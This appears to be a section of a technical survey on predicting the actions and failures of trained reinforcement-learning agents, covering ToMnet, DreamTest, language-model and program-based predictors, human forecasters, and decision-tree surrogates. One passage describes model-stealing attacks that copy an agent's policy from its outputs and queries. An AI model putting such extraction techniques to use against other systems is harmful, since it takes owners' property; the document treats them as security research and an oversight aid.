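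The next population consisted of agents that planned the best route to their favourite of four objects. ToMnet was given up to ten isolated moves, each from a different past episode, and the probability it assigned to the agent's true action increased with the number of moves. It did better than chance even with no past moves, because some behaviour, such as walking out of a corner, was common to all agents in this population. In a variant, a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for every step and so usually took the nearest object. ToMnet could tell the two types apart from one full episode. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object again. For an agent that had taken the nearest object, it mostly predicted another choice of the nearest, whatever the object was.

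Only the last populations were trained by reinforcement learning. Some of these agents were blind and received only their previous action and reward, some saw the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. Each group came from 30 separately trained networks. The researchers made four agents from each network by swapping the input channels that represent the objects, so that an agent that had sought the blue object now sought the pink one.

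The results are average logarithmic losses. The right-hand column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that ToMnet gave to the action the agent took.

| Information about the new agent | Loss | Probability given to the true action |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 33% |
| Current state and the episode so far | 0.98 | 38% |
| Current state and past episodes | 0.86 | 42% |
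| All three | 0.73 | 48% |
| All three, but with the character summary of a random agent | 1.69 | 18% |

Guessing evenly among the five actions would give each a probability of 20%, so a summary of the wrong agent was worse than no information. The loss was almost the same for agents in the training set (0.72) as for new ones (0.73), which is good evidence that ToMnet had not just memorised individuals. However, the new agents came from the same training procedure and the same kinds of maze. The action ToMnet rated most likely can be right much more often than 48% of the time, because that figure is not an accuracy score. The paper doesn't report how random the agents' own choices were, so the gap between ToMnet's loss and the entropy floor is unknown.

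ToMnet also separated the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following the wall on its left and the other by following the wall on its right.

### When the agent knows less than the predictor

A predictor given the whole grid as input can make errors by relying on information that the agent can't see. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to study a similar problem in children. Sally leaves an object in one place, and somebody moves it while she is away. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will expect her to look in the original place.

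*Machine Theory of Mind* recreated a false-belief test on a grid. An agent with a 5×5 field of view passed its favourite object, then had to visit another square before coming back for it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. If the swap happened out of sight, the agent's next move did not change. ToMnet, whose input included every swap, predicted this pattern for agents that were not in its training data, but it overestimated the effect of distant swaps and did not learn a sharp boundary. Its predictions were much the same when the training data contained no swaps.

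A network could produce this result without any notion of belief if it had learned that changes more than two squares away do not affect the next move. But the researchers also trained ToMnet on agents whose fields of view ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, without giving it the sizes. Its predictions varied with the agent, so it must have learned from past behaviour how far each one could see. It also predicted that agents would correct course later, after discovering the swap. Whether this amounts to understanding beliefs matters little for forecasting. The experiments show that a predictor can learn from behaviour which parts of the state an agent responds to. They did not test predictors that see less than the agent.

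### Predicting failure from the start of an episode

Finding the situations that make an agent fail is slow if every candidate has to be run in a simulator. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that predicts which starting configurations will cause failures. In one task, where the agent has to park a car, a configuration consists of the car's position and heading, the target space and the occupied spaces. Indago trains a classifier on configurations from the agent's training, each marked as a success or a failure. It then searches for new configurations with a high predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only on those. It found 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many configurations at random and picked the ones that seemed most likely to cause a failure.

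Indago learns to predict an episode's result directly from its start, without predicting the agent's actions or anything else in between. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) trains a single model to imitate both the agent and its environment. The model builds an internal summary of the situation from a starting configuration. At each step, it predicts the agent's action and uses that action to update the summary. From the summary, it also estimates whether the episode has ended and, if so, whether it ended in failure. The model runs many such imagined episodes and averages the results into a failure score, without running the simulator or querying the agent.

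This method predicts the agent's actions from records alone, but those records are the agent's training log, which contains every observation, action and reward. An outsider would rarely have such a log.

The part of the model that imitates the agent is a behaviour clone. Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy by R-squared, the share of the variation in the agent's actions that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average action scores 0. The clone scored 0.82 for Parking, 0.79 for Humanoid (a simulated body that must stay upright) and 0.64 for DonkeyCar, where the agent drives from camera images. The typical error in DonkeyCar was therefore about 60% as large as the normal spread of the agent's actions. These scores can't be compared with the percentages for Atari games, because steering and joint movements are continuous, while Atari actions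 are discrete.

To compare failure predictions, Xu and colleagues ranked configurations from most to least suspicious and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly what you get by finding, for each true failure, the share of configurations ranked at or above it that are true failures, and then averaging those shares. A random ranking gives an area about equal to the share of all configurations that fail.

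| Task | Random order | Indago's classifier | Best model using only the start | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.235 | 0.304 | 0.422 |

DreamTest did best in every task, although its lead over the best simpler model in Humanoid was too small to rule out chance. To check whether its advantage came from the richer training data rather than from imagining episodes, Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on DreamTest's internal representation of the starting configuration, using the success and failure labels in the log. The score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking, but barely changed in Humanoid. This may be because a humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, while a car's success depends on how the agent handles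 each bend.

Most of the configurations that DreamTest selected still did not reveal a new failure. With 50 simulator configurations per method, its best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 in Humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best rival combinations of model and search found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. But DreamTest is very useful to a tester, since random configurations produced fewer than one failure in Parking.

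A training log can also go out of date as the agent changes. When Xu and colleagues reran about 4,500 of the logged Parking configurations with the finished agent, only 2% of the outcomes changed. But 71 of those changes were from failure to success, so about 60% of the failures recorded for those configurations did not recur. Some of this may be chance, but much of it is probably because the agent had improved since the recording. Zhao and colleagues and *Machine Theory of Mind* avoided the problem by studying agents that had stopped learning. If a deployed agent kept learning, any record of its behaviour would go out of date, and the record of rare events would become unreliable first.

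Xu and colleagues also tested the same agent from new starting configurations, such as parking spaces absent from training or roads with sharper bends. DreamTest scored highest on all five of these sets, though its lead was slight on the unfamiliar parking spaces (0.067 against 0.058). This is a fairly mild form of shift, because the agent and the physics did not change.

### Why an inaccurate forecast can still rank failures

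DreamTest's imagined episodes drift away from real ones. After 30 steps, the typical error in the predicted state was 0.62 in Parking, 0.48 in Humanoid and 0.55 in DonkeyCar, in units where 1 is the normal spread of each quantity. Assuming that nothing had changed since the start would have given errors of 1.03 to 1.96. Predicting the average training episode every time is a better baseline, and it gave errors of 0.91, 0.53 and 0.60. DreamTest's error was about a third lower than this baseline's in Parking, but less than 10% lower in the other two tasks.

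Xu and colleagues report the state error only at 30 steps. *BeJEPA* (2026) measures how state error grows over time on a real humanoid robot, using a learned model of the robot's movements. The model received the robot's actual actions, so none of the error came from predicting the agent. A surrogate that also had to predict the actions would have a second source of error. Over 64 steps of 20 milliseconds each, the average error in the model's internal features grew roughly linearly. The model's estimates of the robot's position and heading stayed close for about eight steps, or 0.16 seconds, and later drifted substantially.

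Rankings can remain accurate despite much of this drift because they depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose an agent crashes in 80% of runs on one road and 20% on another. A model that scores them 0.20 and 0.05 badly underestimates both risks, but a tester who follows its ranking still tries the more dangerous road first. DreamTest makes similar underestimates in DonkeyCar, where the imagined car can drive on past the point of the real crash. This pushes the failure scores towards zero without necessarily changing their order. Predicting the exact actions also matters less for ranking, as it does for other event forecasts.

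Averaging over many imagined episodes also helps. With only one episode per configuration, the DonkeyCar score fell from 0.393 to 0.283. Cutting the episodes to half their maximum length lowered it to 0.293, so the later steps were useful despite their larger errors. Part of that drop may have occurred because the failure detector learned only from the final states of episodes, while shortened episodes often stop in the middle, where it had no training examples.

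This tolerance applies only to ranking. Xu and colleagues warn that the scores may not be accurate probabilities, because they showed the model extra failures during training. An operator who needs to know whether the car will turn left in two seconds would depend on the details that DreamTest gets wrong.

### Other predictors from 2025 and 2026

Several recent predictors come from research on agents that must anticipate teammates or opponents. *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses ToMnet's character network for teammates, but averages the summaries of past episodes instead of adding them, so that the number of episodes can vary. *TransAM* (2025) uses only one agent's own observations, actions and rewards to reconstruct what the other agents are seeing and doing. Training the network still requires the other agents' true observations and actions as targets.

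Other studies predict something coarser than the next action. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts which of a fixed list of intentions a partner has in the cooking game Overcooked, such as picking up an onion. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) predicts an opponent's destination as a heatmap over the grid, from a partial record of its movements. It labels the destinations in hindsight. If the opponent later reaches food, that square is the label for the steps leading up to it. If it reaches nothing before the episode ends, the label is its final position, which could be wrong if it was still on its way to food. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) also predicts destinations, but for simulated pedestrians and using labelled beliefs and desires. *The Pursuit of Diversity*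 (2025) extends Indago to search for more varied failures, but still predicts them from the starting configuration alone.

Most of these tasks are simple games or short simulated episodes, and few of the target agents plan far ahead. Chung and colleagues used a more demanding test, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, to compare predictors with and without access to the agent's internal state.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) applies a similar approach to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. From one recorded response, its forecaster estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again, or how the answer would change if part of the question were missing. The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same response. But its training starts from a copy of the target model's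 weights, so an outsider with only the recorded responses could not build it. It performed worse when it started from random weights instead.

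## Language models, written programs and people as predictors

Zhao and colleagues used 500 recorded episodes to train a predictor for one agent in one game, and ToMnet needed a population of agents for training. An observer new to an agent may have seen only a few dozen steps. A large language model has already processed text about cars, hills and video games, and a person has similar experience. This general knowledge can make up for missing data, but it can also lead a predictor to expect something the agent doesn't do.

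### Prompting a language model with the record

In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models with no extra training could predict trained agents. They recorded agents in seven simulated control tasks and drew about 2,000 test steps from the recordings. In MountainCar, the agent rocks a car back and forth to get it up a hill. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-link chain, and in Pendulum it balances a rod. The other four tasks were landing a spacecraft and using a robot arm to push, slide or lift an object.

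Each prompt described the task, listed the agent's most recent states, actions and rewards, and asked the language model to predict the next action, work out the previous action from the states before and after it, or predict how the state would change. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering but had no access to any reasoning by the agent. The task description explained how the environment responds to actions, which a strictly black-box surrogate would have to learn.

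The table gives average scores from prompts that numbered the recorded steps, which usually improved the scores. For the next state, a language model only had to predict whether each quantity would rise, fall or stay the same, but its answer apparently had to be right for every quantity to count as correct.

| Task | Next action, by chance | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | Next state, all three models |
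|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 33% | 81% | 69% | 87% | 34–41% |
| Acrobot | 33% | 46% | 45% | 65% | 0–0.4% |
| Pendulum | 10% | 17% | 4% | 12% | 5–8% |

Lu and colleagues highlight accuracy of over 75% on MountainCar, compared with one-third by chance. But chance is a weak baseline, because an agent building up momentum pushes the same way for many steps before reversing. If the agent changed its action ten times in a 100-step episode, the rule "same action as last time" would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than any average in the table. Lu and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the language models may have added little to it.

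Accuracy was much lower on Acrobot than on MountainCar, although both have three actions. Lu and colleagues suggest that common knowledge about cars and hills helped the language models with MountainCar. No language model reached a reasonable accuracy on the robot-arm tasks, where each action consists of four continuous numbers.

The state predictions were worse. Acrobot's state has six quantities, so guessing "rise" or "fall" at random for each would get all six right 1.6% of the time, and none of the three averages reached that. A predictor like this can't forecast several steps ahead by simulating the environment. Newer language models may do better, since *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) found that more capable models simulated moves in text-based gridworlds more accurately.

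The form of the question also affected accuracy. In Pendulum, the action is a continuous force, and Lu and colleagues divided its range into ten bins. GPT-3.5's best score was 39% when it had to choose a bin and 57% when it gave a number, which the researchers then sorted into the same bins. They suspect that choosing a bin requires extra arithmetic. If so, it is better to ask for the number and sort it with ordinary code.

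Longer histories improved the language models' predictions at first, then stopped helping or even made them worse. GPT-3.5 did best overall with three to five past steps, depending on the task, and GPT-4o with one or two. On Acrobot, Llama3-70B did best with no history at all. Removing the task description made most predictions worse, even though the recorded numbers stayed the same, so the models seem to have relied heavily on information about what the agent was supposed to achieve.

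### Assuming that the agent is competent

A predictor that knows the task can predict many actions correctly by working out what a good agent would do, without learning anything about the agent it is observing. Such a predictor scores well if the agent rarely makes mistakes, but it predicts none of those mistakes, which are what an overseer most needs to foresee.

A predictor can also be wrong about what counts as good behaviour in the task. Near the end of a MountainCar episode, the trained agents kept accelerating right until they crossed the finish line. GPT-3.5 often predicted that they would accelerate left to avoid overshooting, which the task does not penalise. Giving the model a longer history did not correct this. A similar mistake could happen with the box in the gridworld. In Sokoban, a box stuck in a corner usually loses the game, so a predictor familiar with Sokoban might expect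 the agent to avoid pushing the box into a corner, even though the agent's visible score rewards the shorter route.

Lu and colleagues looked for this bias by asking language models to accept or reject proposed actions at 50 steps of MountainCar. They compared the verdicts with both the agent's actual choices and a human reviewer's judgement. GPT-4o scored higher against the reviewer (85%) than against the agent (81%), as expected if it was judging which actions were sensible. But GPT-3.5 scored lower against the reviewer (60%) than against the agent (67%), and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

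The prompts may have encouraged the error, because they described the agent as "optimally trained". Assuming the agent was competent plausibly explains some of the mistakes, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A better test would use an agent with a known fault and a prompt that doesn't describe the agent's skill.

### Writing the agent's rule as a program

One way to tie a language model's guesses to the record is to have it write them as programs, which anyone can run on the recorded steps to see whether they fit. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, do this with a method called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). It works as follows:

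1. A language model receives the recorded observations and actions and writes 30 short Python programs, each a guess at the agent's rule. The prompt tells it to assume that the agent follows fixed rules, even if the agent is more complicated than that.
2. Each program gets a starting weight based on the probability that the language model gave to its text.
3. ROTE runs the programs on the recorded steps and increases the weight of those that reproduce the agent's actions. It requests replacements for programs that match none of them.
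4. The programs run on the current observation and vote on the next action, and each vote counts according to the program's weight.

The weights follow Bayes' rule:

$$P(\lambda\mid\text{record})\propto P_0(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is a program, $P_0(\lambda)$ is its starting weight, and $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the observation and action at step $i$. ROTE allows for noise by giving the program's chosen action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and dividing $\varepsilon$ equally among the other actions. A program can then survive an occasional mismatch.

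For example, take a gridworld with six actions and a noise rate of 5%. The action that a program predicts gets a probability of 0.95, and each of the other five gets 0.01. Program A walks right until it reaches a wall, then turns back. Program B heads for the nearest green block, which is straight up. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the agent moves right, the new weight of program A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.01}\approx0.99.$$

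If A predicts "right" again and B predicts "up", ROTE now gives "right" a probability of 94% and "up" 2%. If the agent goes up, the two programs return to equal weights. The weights don't change when both programs predict the same action.

The weights compare the programs only with each other. Suppose the agent follows a third rule, and over 20 steps A matches eight of its actions and B matches four. The odds in favour of A are 95⁴, or about 81 million to one. ROTE would give A's next prediction a probability of 95%, although A has been right only 40% of the time. The share of recorded actions that the leading program reproduces is therefore a useful check on ROTE's confidence.

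### How well ROTE predicted

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on ten hand-written agents in a gridworld called Construction. Some patrolled the walls, while others planned routes to collect coloured blocks. The researchers then asked ten people to act out the same behaviours. In a third test, language-model agents did chores in a simulated home, and the task was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

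The table compares ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, a form of inverse planning. Inverse planning infers goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible, then predicts what an agent with those goals and beliefs would do. Each figure is the best result from three fairly small language models.

| Target | Forecast | Even guessing | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM |
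|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agents | Several steps | 17% | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People | Several steps | 17% | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents | Next tool | 5% | 54% | 33% | 5% |

AutoToM never did much better than guessing in the tests. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero, which suggests it failed to produce usable answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well inverse planning would work with a stronger language model.

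ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning in all three tests. In Construction, the behaviour cloning model had trained on many recordings of the same ten agents, while ROTE saw only the first 20 steps of the current run. When Jha and colleagues moved the hand-written agents to a new map, ROTE reused its old programs and was still more accurate than the other methods, though less accurate than on the original map.

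Twenty-five people also made predictions. ROTE's accuracy was not significantly different from theirs on the hand-written agents, even though the people saw three extra example runs. With so few people, this doesn't show that the two were equally good. ROTE did better on some repetitive behaviours, such as moving up and down, and people did better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

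A program can represent senseless behaviour as easily as sensible behaviour, so ROTE need not assume the agent is competent. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses this property to study mistakes. It has a language model edit a correct puzzle-solving program so that it should give the same wrong answer as a particular person or machine.

None of ROTE's targets was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so its results are only indirect evidence about such policies. Some trained agents, such as the wall-following agents that ToMnet distinguished, follow rules that would fit in a short program. Others may respond to patterns in camera images in ways that no short program can reproduce.

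### Recent language models

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve more recent language models a similar task. The targets were 75 hidden programs that played five games, including poker and a snake game. Each language model watched a target play, wrote a program to reproduce its actions, and revised the program over five rounds. It could also write opponents to provoke informative behaviour from the target.

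Rahmani and colleagues measured the distance between the two programs' actions on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses such as betting 90 chips instead of 100. GPT-5 removed 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the target, and the weakest model removed 34%. Choosing the opponents made little difference to GPT-5, whose average distance was 0.15 when it could choose them and 0.16 when it only watched.

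GPT-5's notes on the snake game show how a predictor can start by assuming sensible behaviour and then correct for a particular agent's habits. GPT-5's first hypothesis was that the target moved towards food. After finding a case where the target went up although a food-chasing rule predicted left, it concluded that the target tended to move vertically when two routes were equally short.

Rahmani and colleagues also tried a method modelled on ROTE that generated five candidate programs from a single round of observation. With GPT-5 its average distance was 0.23, so repeated revision worked better. However, the method generated only a sixth as many programs as ROTE itself. After repeated revision, between 16% and 55% of final programs, depending on the language model, were worse than an earlier version.

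GPT-5.5's average distance improved from 0.15 with little reasoning and a basic set of tools to 0.08 with more reasoning and better tools. The figures Lu and colleagues obtained in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what language models can do now. But the targets in *RevengeBench* were deterministic programs of at most a few hundred lines, written by language models. A neural policy could be much harder to reconstruct.

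### People watching a trained agent

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict a trained agent and another person at the same game, in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds and landed successfully about 10% of the time. They then watched 20 recorded landing attempts by an agent trained with reinforcement learning and 20 by a human player. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the flight, and the participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. They received no feedback between guesses.

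Participants were right about 59% of the time for the agent and 67% for the human. In a statistical model of all the guesses, the gap was nine percentage points. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, a participant who always guessed "success" would have done slightly better on the agent than the average participant. That strategy would have missed every failure, while the participants foresaw 54% to 58% of the agent's failures. They also wrongly expected failure in about 40% of its successful landings. A supervisor who predicted as well as the participants and stepped in whenever failure seemed likely would have interrupted many successful landings and still missed nearly half of the failures.

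Half the participants knew whether each pilot was a person or a machine and half did not, but the gap was similar in both groups. Kandul and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the way the agent flew. The agent tended to come down outside the flags and then slide along the ground between them, while people usually steadied the craft above the target before coming down. The study appears to have used only one trained agent and one human player, so another pair might have produced a different gap.

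The participants did not notice that the agent was harder to predict. Those who were better at landing were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. Practising a task may therefore make supervisors overconfident without helping them foresee an agent's failures.

In a later study, *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) showed 86 people three games by a neural network that played four-in-a-row on a 36-square board, then asked them to predict its exact next move in four positions. Ten people were right in the first position, three in each of the next two and 80 in the fourth. Their average accuracy of 28% is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy in any one position.

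Koujalgi and colleagues also graded each guess by how highly the agent had rated the guessed square. By that measure, most guesses in the second and third positions were very good. People had found moves that the agent rated highly but did not make, as one would expect if they assumed it was competent. Most participants had also seen charts of the agent's ratings for its earlier moves, so this was not purely outside prediction. *ReShap* (2026) instead tests whether people can read a decision tree copied from an agent and work out what the tree will do.

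### Data, cost and typical errors

| Predictor | Evidence about the agent | Cost of predictions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model (Lu and colleagues) | A few recent steps, plus a task description | A new written answer for each one | Predicts a sensible action instead of the agent's |
| Written programs (Jha and colleagues) | About 20 steps | 30 programs at the start, then very little | Trusts the best-fitting program even if none fits well |
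| People (Kandul and colleagues) | Half to three-quarters of the flight in question | About 0.75 Swiss francs each, including practice | May misread an agent that does not act like a person |

A written program costs less per prediction the more it is used. In *RevengeBench*, reconstructing one target cost between $0.06 and about $13, depending on the language model, and the finished program could then make any number of predictions almost for free. At the rate that Kandul and colleagues paid, a million human predictions would cost 750,000 francs. A short program can also predict a self-driving car's next action before the car takes it, while a person, or a language model that writes out its reasoning at every step, would often be too slow.

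## Experiments that query the agent, and surrogates written as rules

With query access, an observer can submit a situation to the agent instead of waiting for it to arise. If the box is next to a corner in one of every thousand steps, a passive observer needs about 100,000 recorded steps to collect 100 examples, while someone who can submit grids needs 100 queries. The observer can also query the agent in the states a surrogate reaches when it runs on its own, as DAgger requires. Queries also allow small experiments, such as moving the box by one square and submitting the grid again to see whether the box's position affects the agent's choice. This is hard to tell from recorded play, where several things usually change at once.

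The experimenter has to know which inputs are realistic. This is easy on a small grid, where almost any arrangement of agent and box on free squares could occur. It is harder in Walker2D, a simulation of a two-legged body, which gives the agent 17 numbers at every step, mostly the positions and speeds of body parts. Seventeen numbers picked at random will usually describe a posture the body can't get into, but the agent's network returns an action anyway. A surrogate trained on these actions may predict poorly on inputs that do occur, even if it is accurate on the impossible ones.

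### Copying an agent from its actions

Computer security researchers study how closely an outsider can copy a model from its outputs, since the model may be valuable property. Their experiments also measure how much an agent's actions reveal about its policy.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, copied agents that played Cartpole. The outsider in their setup could run the agent in its normal environment and see the states and actions, but could not set the states or see the action probabilities. This access is closer to passive observation than to querying the agent, though the outsider could make unlimited new recordings. The outsider also had the environment and could train other agents in it.

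In the first stage, Chen and colleagues tried to identify which of five algorithms had trained the target. For this stage alone, they used Pong as well as Cartpole. They trained 50 agents with each algorithm in each game, then trained a recurrent network to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. In Cartpole, the network was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. They split the data by sequence, so the test may have included sequences from agents also used in training. The network's accuracy of 72% to 80% on new agents with different training settings or an extra layer is a better guide.

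In the second stage, a copy acted in the environment while another network tried to tell its behaviour from the target's, and the copy adjusted until the two were hard to distinguish. Chen and colleagues report that the copies reached 100% of the target's score and 97% fidelity. They repeated the process until a copy's score matched the target's, so the 100% is partly a result of selection. The fidelity figure comes from comparing the policies' distributions of actions, not from counting the states in which they chose the same action. This comparison is informative only if it is made state by state, because two Cartpole policies that each push left half the time have the same distribution of actions over a whole run, even if they disagree in every state.

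### Copying without knowing the inputs

In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) gave the outsider much less access. It could submit any list of numbers and see the agent's action, but it had no access to the environment, no recordings, and no information about what the numbers meant or their range.

The method's first guess at the input distribution draws each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then improves the guess in rounds, each time moving the distribution towards the inputs where imitation fails. This relies on the assumption that a trained agent behaves in a more complicated way in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones, which should make it hardest to imitate on realistic inputs. Zhuang and colleagues tested this assumption with 600 distributions at different distances from the true one. Imitation error tended to be higher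 for distributions closer to the true one, with rank correlations between error and distance of −0.78 to −0.84.

The table shows the copies' average scores relative to the originals. In the first three tasks, a simulated body has to move forward, and the other three use a simulated robot arm.

| Task | Numbers in each input | Score after 10 million queries | Score after 50 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
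| Hopper | 11 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D | 17 | 97% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 40% | 64% |
| PandaReach | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| PandaPickAndPlace | 25 | 73% | 80% |
| PandaSlide | 24 | 0% | 23% |

For Hopper, five million queries were enough to reach 98%. Finding the right range of inputs took up to four million of them, so most of the queries were needed because the realistic range was unknown. The final distribution treated each number as independent, although the numbers are strongly correlated in real states, so many of the queries must have described impossible postures. In the tasks where the copies did well, getting the range of each number roughly right was apparently enough.

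Zhuang and colleagues measured only the scores, so the fidelity of these copies is unknown. Fidelity and score might differ a lot in PandaSlide, where the robot has to hit an object towards a target, then wait while it slides. The copy mostly learned the actions that didn't matter, so it could have agreed with the original at most steps and still missed the hit.

An owner can also make queries much less useful. When the agent returned random actions for inputs outside its valid range, the copies of the three moving bodies scored between 0% and 7%. An auditor with query access should therefore ask the owner for the valid range and, if possible, some recorded states.

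### VIPER and the agent's own values

A neural copy is as hard to read as the original. A decision tree is easier, because it reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, builds one as follows:

1. The agent plays several games, and VIPER records the states and the agent's actions.
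2. VIPER draws a training set from these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly, and fits a tree to it.
3. The tree plays several games. VIPER records the states it reaches, adds the action the agent would have taken in each, and returns to step 2 with all the data so far.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

The difference from DAgger is in step 2. VIPER draws each state with a probability proportional to

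$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and $V(s)$ is the total if it follows its policy from the start. If the worst action would cost 20 points in one state and 0.1 in another, VIPER draws the first state 200 times as often.

This makes the trees much smaller. In Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes got a perfect score, while the smallest DAgger tree to do so had 7,967. The agent played from screen images, but the trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. In a version of Cartpole, three nodes were enough. HalfCheetah took 9,757 nodes to reach 96% of the agent's score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic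 Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that deep trees are also hard to interpret, because people can't work through their calculations themselves.

VIPER weights its training examples using the agent's $Q$ values. A DQN agent calculates $Q$ for every action. For agents that do not calculate $Q$, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. An outsider sees only the chosen action and neither of these quantities, so VIPER is a grey-box method. Without the weights, it becomes DAgger with a decision tree, which needs only the agent's actions.

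Another drawback of the weights for prediction is that they reflect what affects the agent's reward, not what matters to the observer. In the box-pushing gridworld, pushing the box into a corner doesn't lower the reward the agent observes. Nothing makes VIPER give that push more weight than a harmless step, so a small tree might get it wrong.

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees because a computer can prove properties of them. For a simplified Pong game, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which scored perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. A fault in a surrogate therefore does not prove a fault in the agent, and a proof that the surrogate never loses would not apply to the agent.

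### Trees from recorded Atari games

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, built trees to predict the actions of Rainbow agents, an improved form of DQN, in 13 Atari games. They used recorded states and actions, without the agents' values or probabilities. A program divided each frame into sprites (connected areas of a single colour) and described each one by its position and velocity. The trees took these descriptions as input.

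The dataset had 25 runs of each game, and each run started with a different number of idle steps. In cross-validation on these runs, accuracy ranged from 74% in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. On five further runs with longer idle periods, it ranged from 58% in Boxing to 99.9% in Kung Fu Master.

Some of the new runs were probably too similar to the old ones. In Space Invaders, accuracy rose from 79% in cross-validation to 99.5% on the new runs, although unfamiliar play should be harder to predict. A deterministic agent in a nearly deterministic game may have repeated much of its earlier play. In a second experiment, the game made the runs more varied by repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one a quarter of the time. Accuracy on new Space Invaders runs in that experiment was 65%.

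Sieusahai and Guzdial also used queries to check whether their surrogates relied on the same information as the agents. This time the surrogate was a set of 100 trees. They altered the sprites that most affected its prediction and gave the altered states to the agent. The agent changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. This suggests some overlap, but they did not test how often the agent changed its action when they altered sprites that the surrogate ignored. The altered screens may also have been impossible in the real game, and an agent might react to any strange screen by changing its action.

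### SILVER and ReShap

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) queries the agent at states near the boundaries between actions. The method reduces each Atari image to 16 features and calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for the agent's output among the features. It then groups states with similar Shapley values, looks for a state on the boundary between each pair of groups, and queries the agent for its action there. Finally, it fits a tree or regression model to these states and actions.

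This produces very little training data. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions form 36 pairs, so the surrogate learns from 36 states. RoadRunner's 18 actions form 153 pairs. The 16 features also appear to come from the agent's own image-processing layers, which an outsider could not use.

*ReShap* drops the boundary search and trains on every state and action from 1,000 episodes. It has the same problem with the source of its features for Atari. In LunarLander, the inputs are eight physical quantities, such as height and speed, so recorded states and actions are enough to build the surrogate.

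Two of the Atari agents in *ReShap* show why a baseline matters. One chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded steps of Ms. Pac-Man, and the other in all 278,159 steps of RoadRunner. A tree with a single leaf always predicts the same action, so it copies either agent perfectly, and *ReShap* rightly treats these results as uninformative. Linear regression did badly in most of the other tests because it treats action numbers as quantities. When actions 2 and 4 fit a state about equally well, it may predict 3, which could be an unrelated move.

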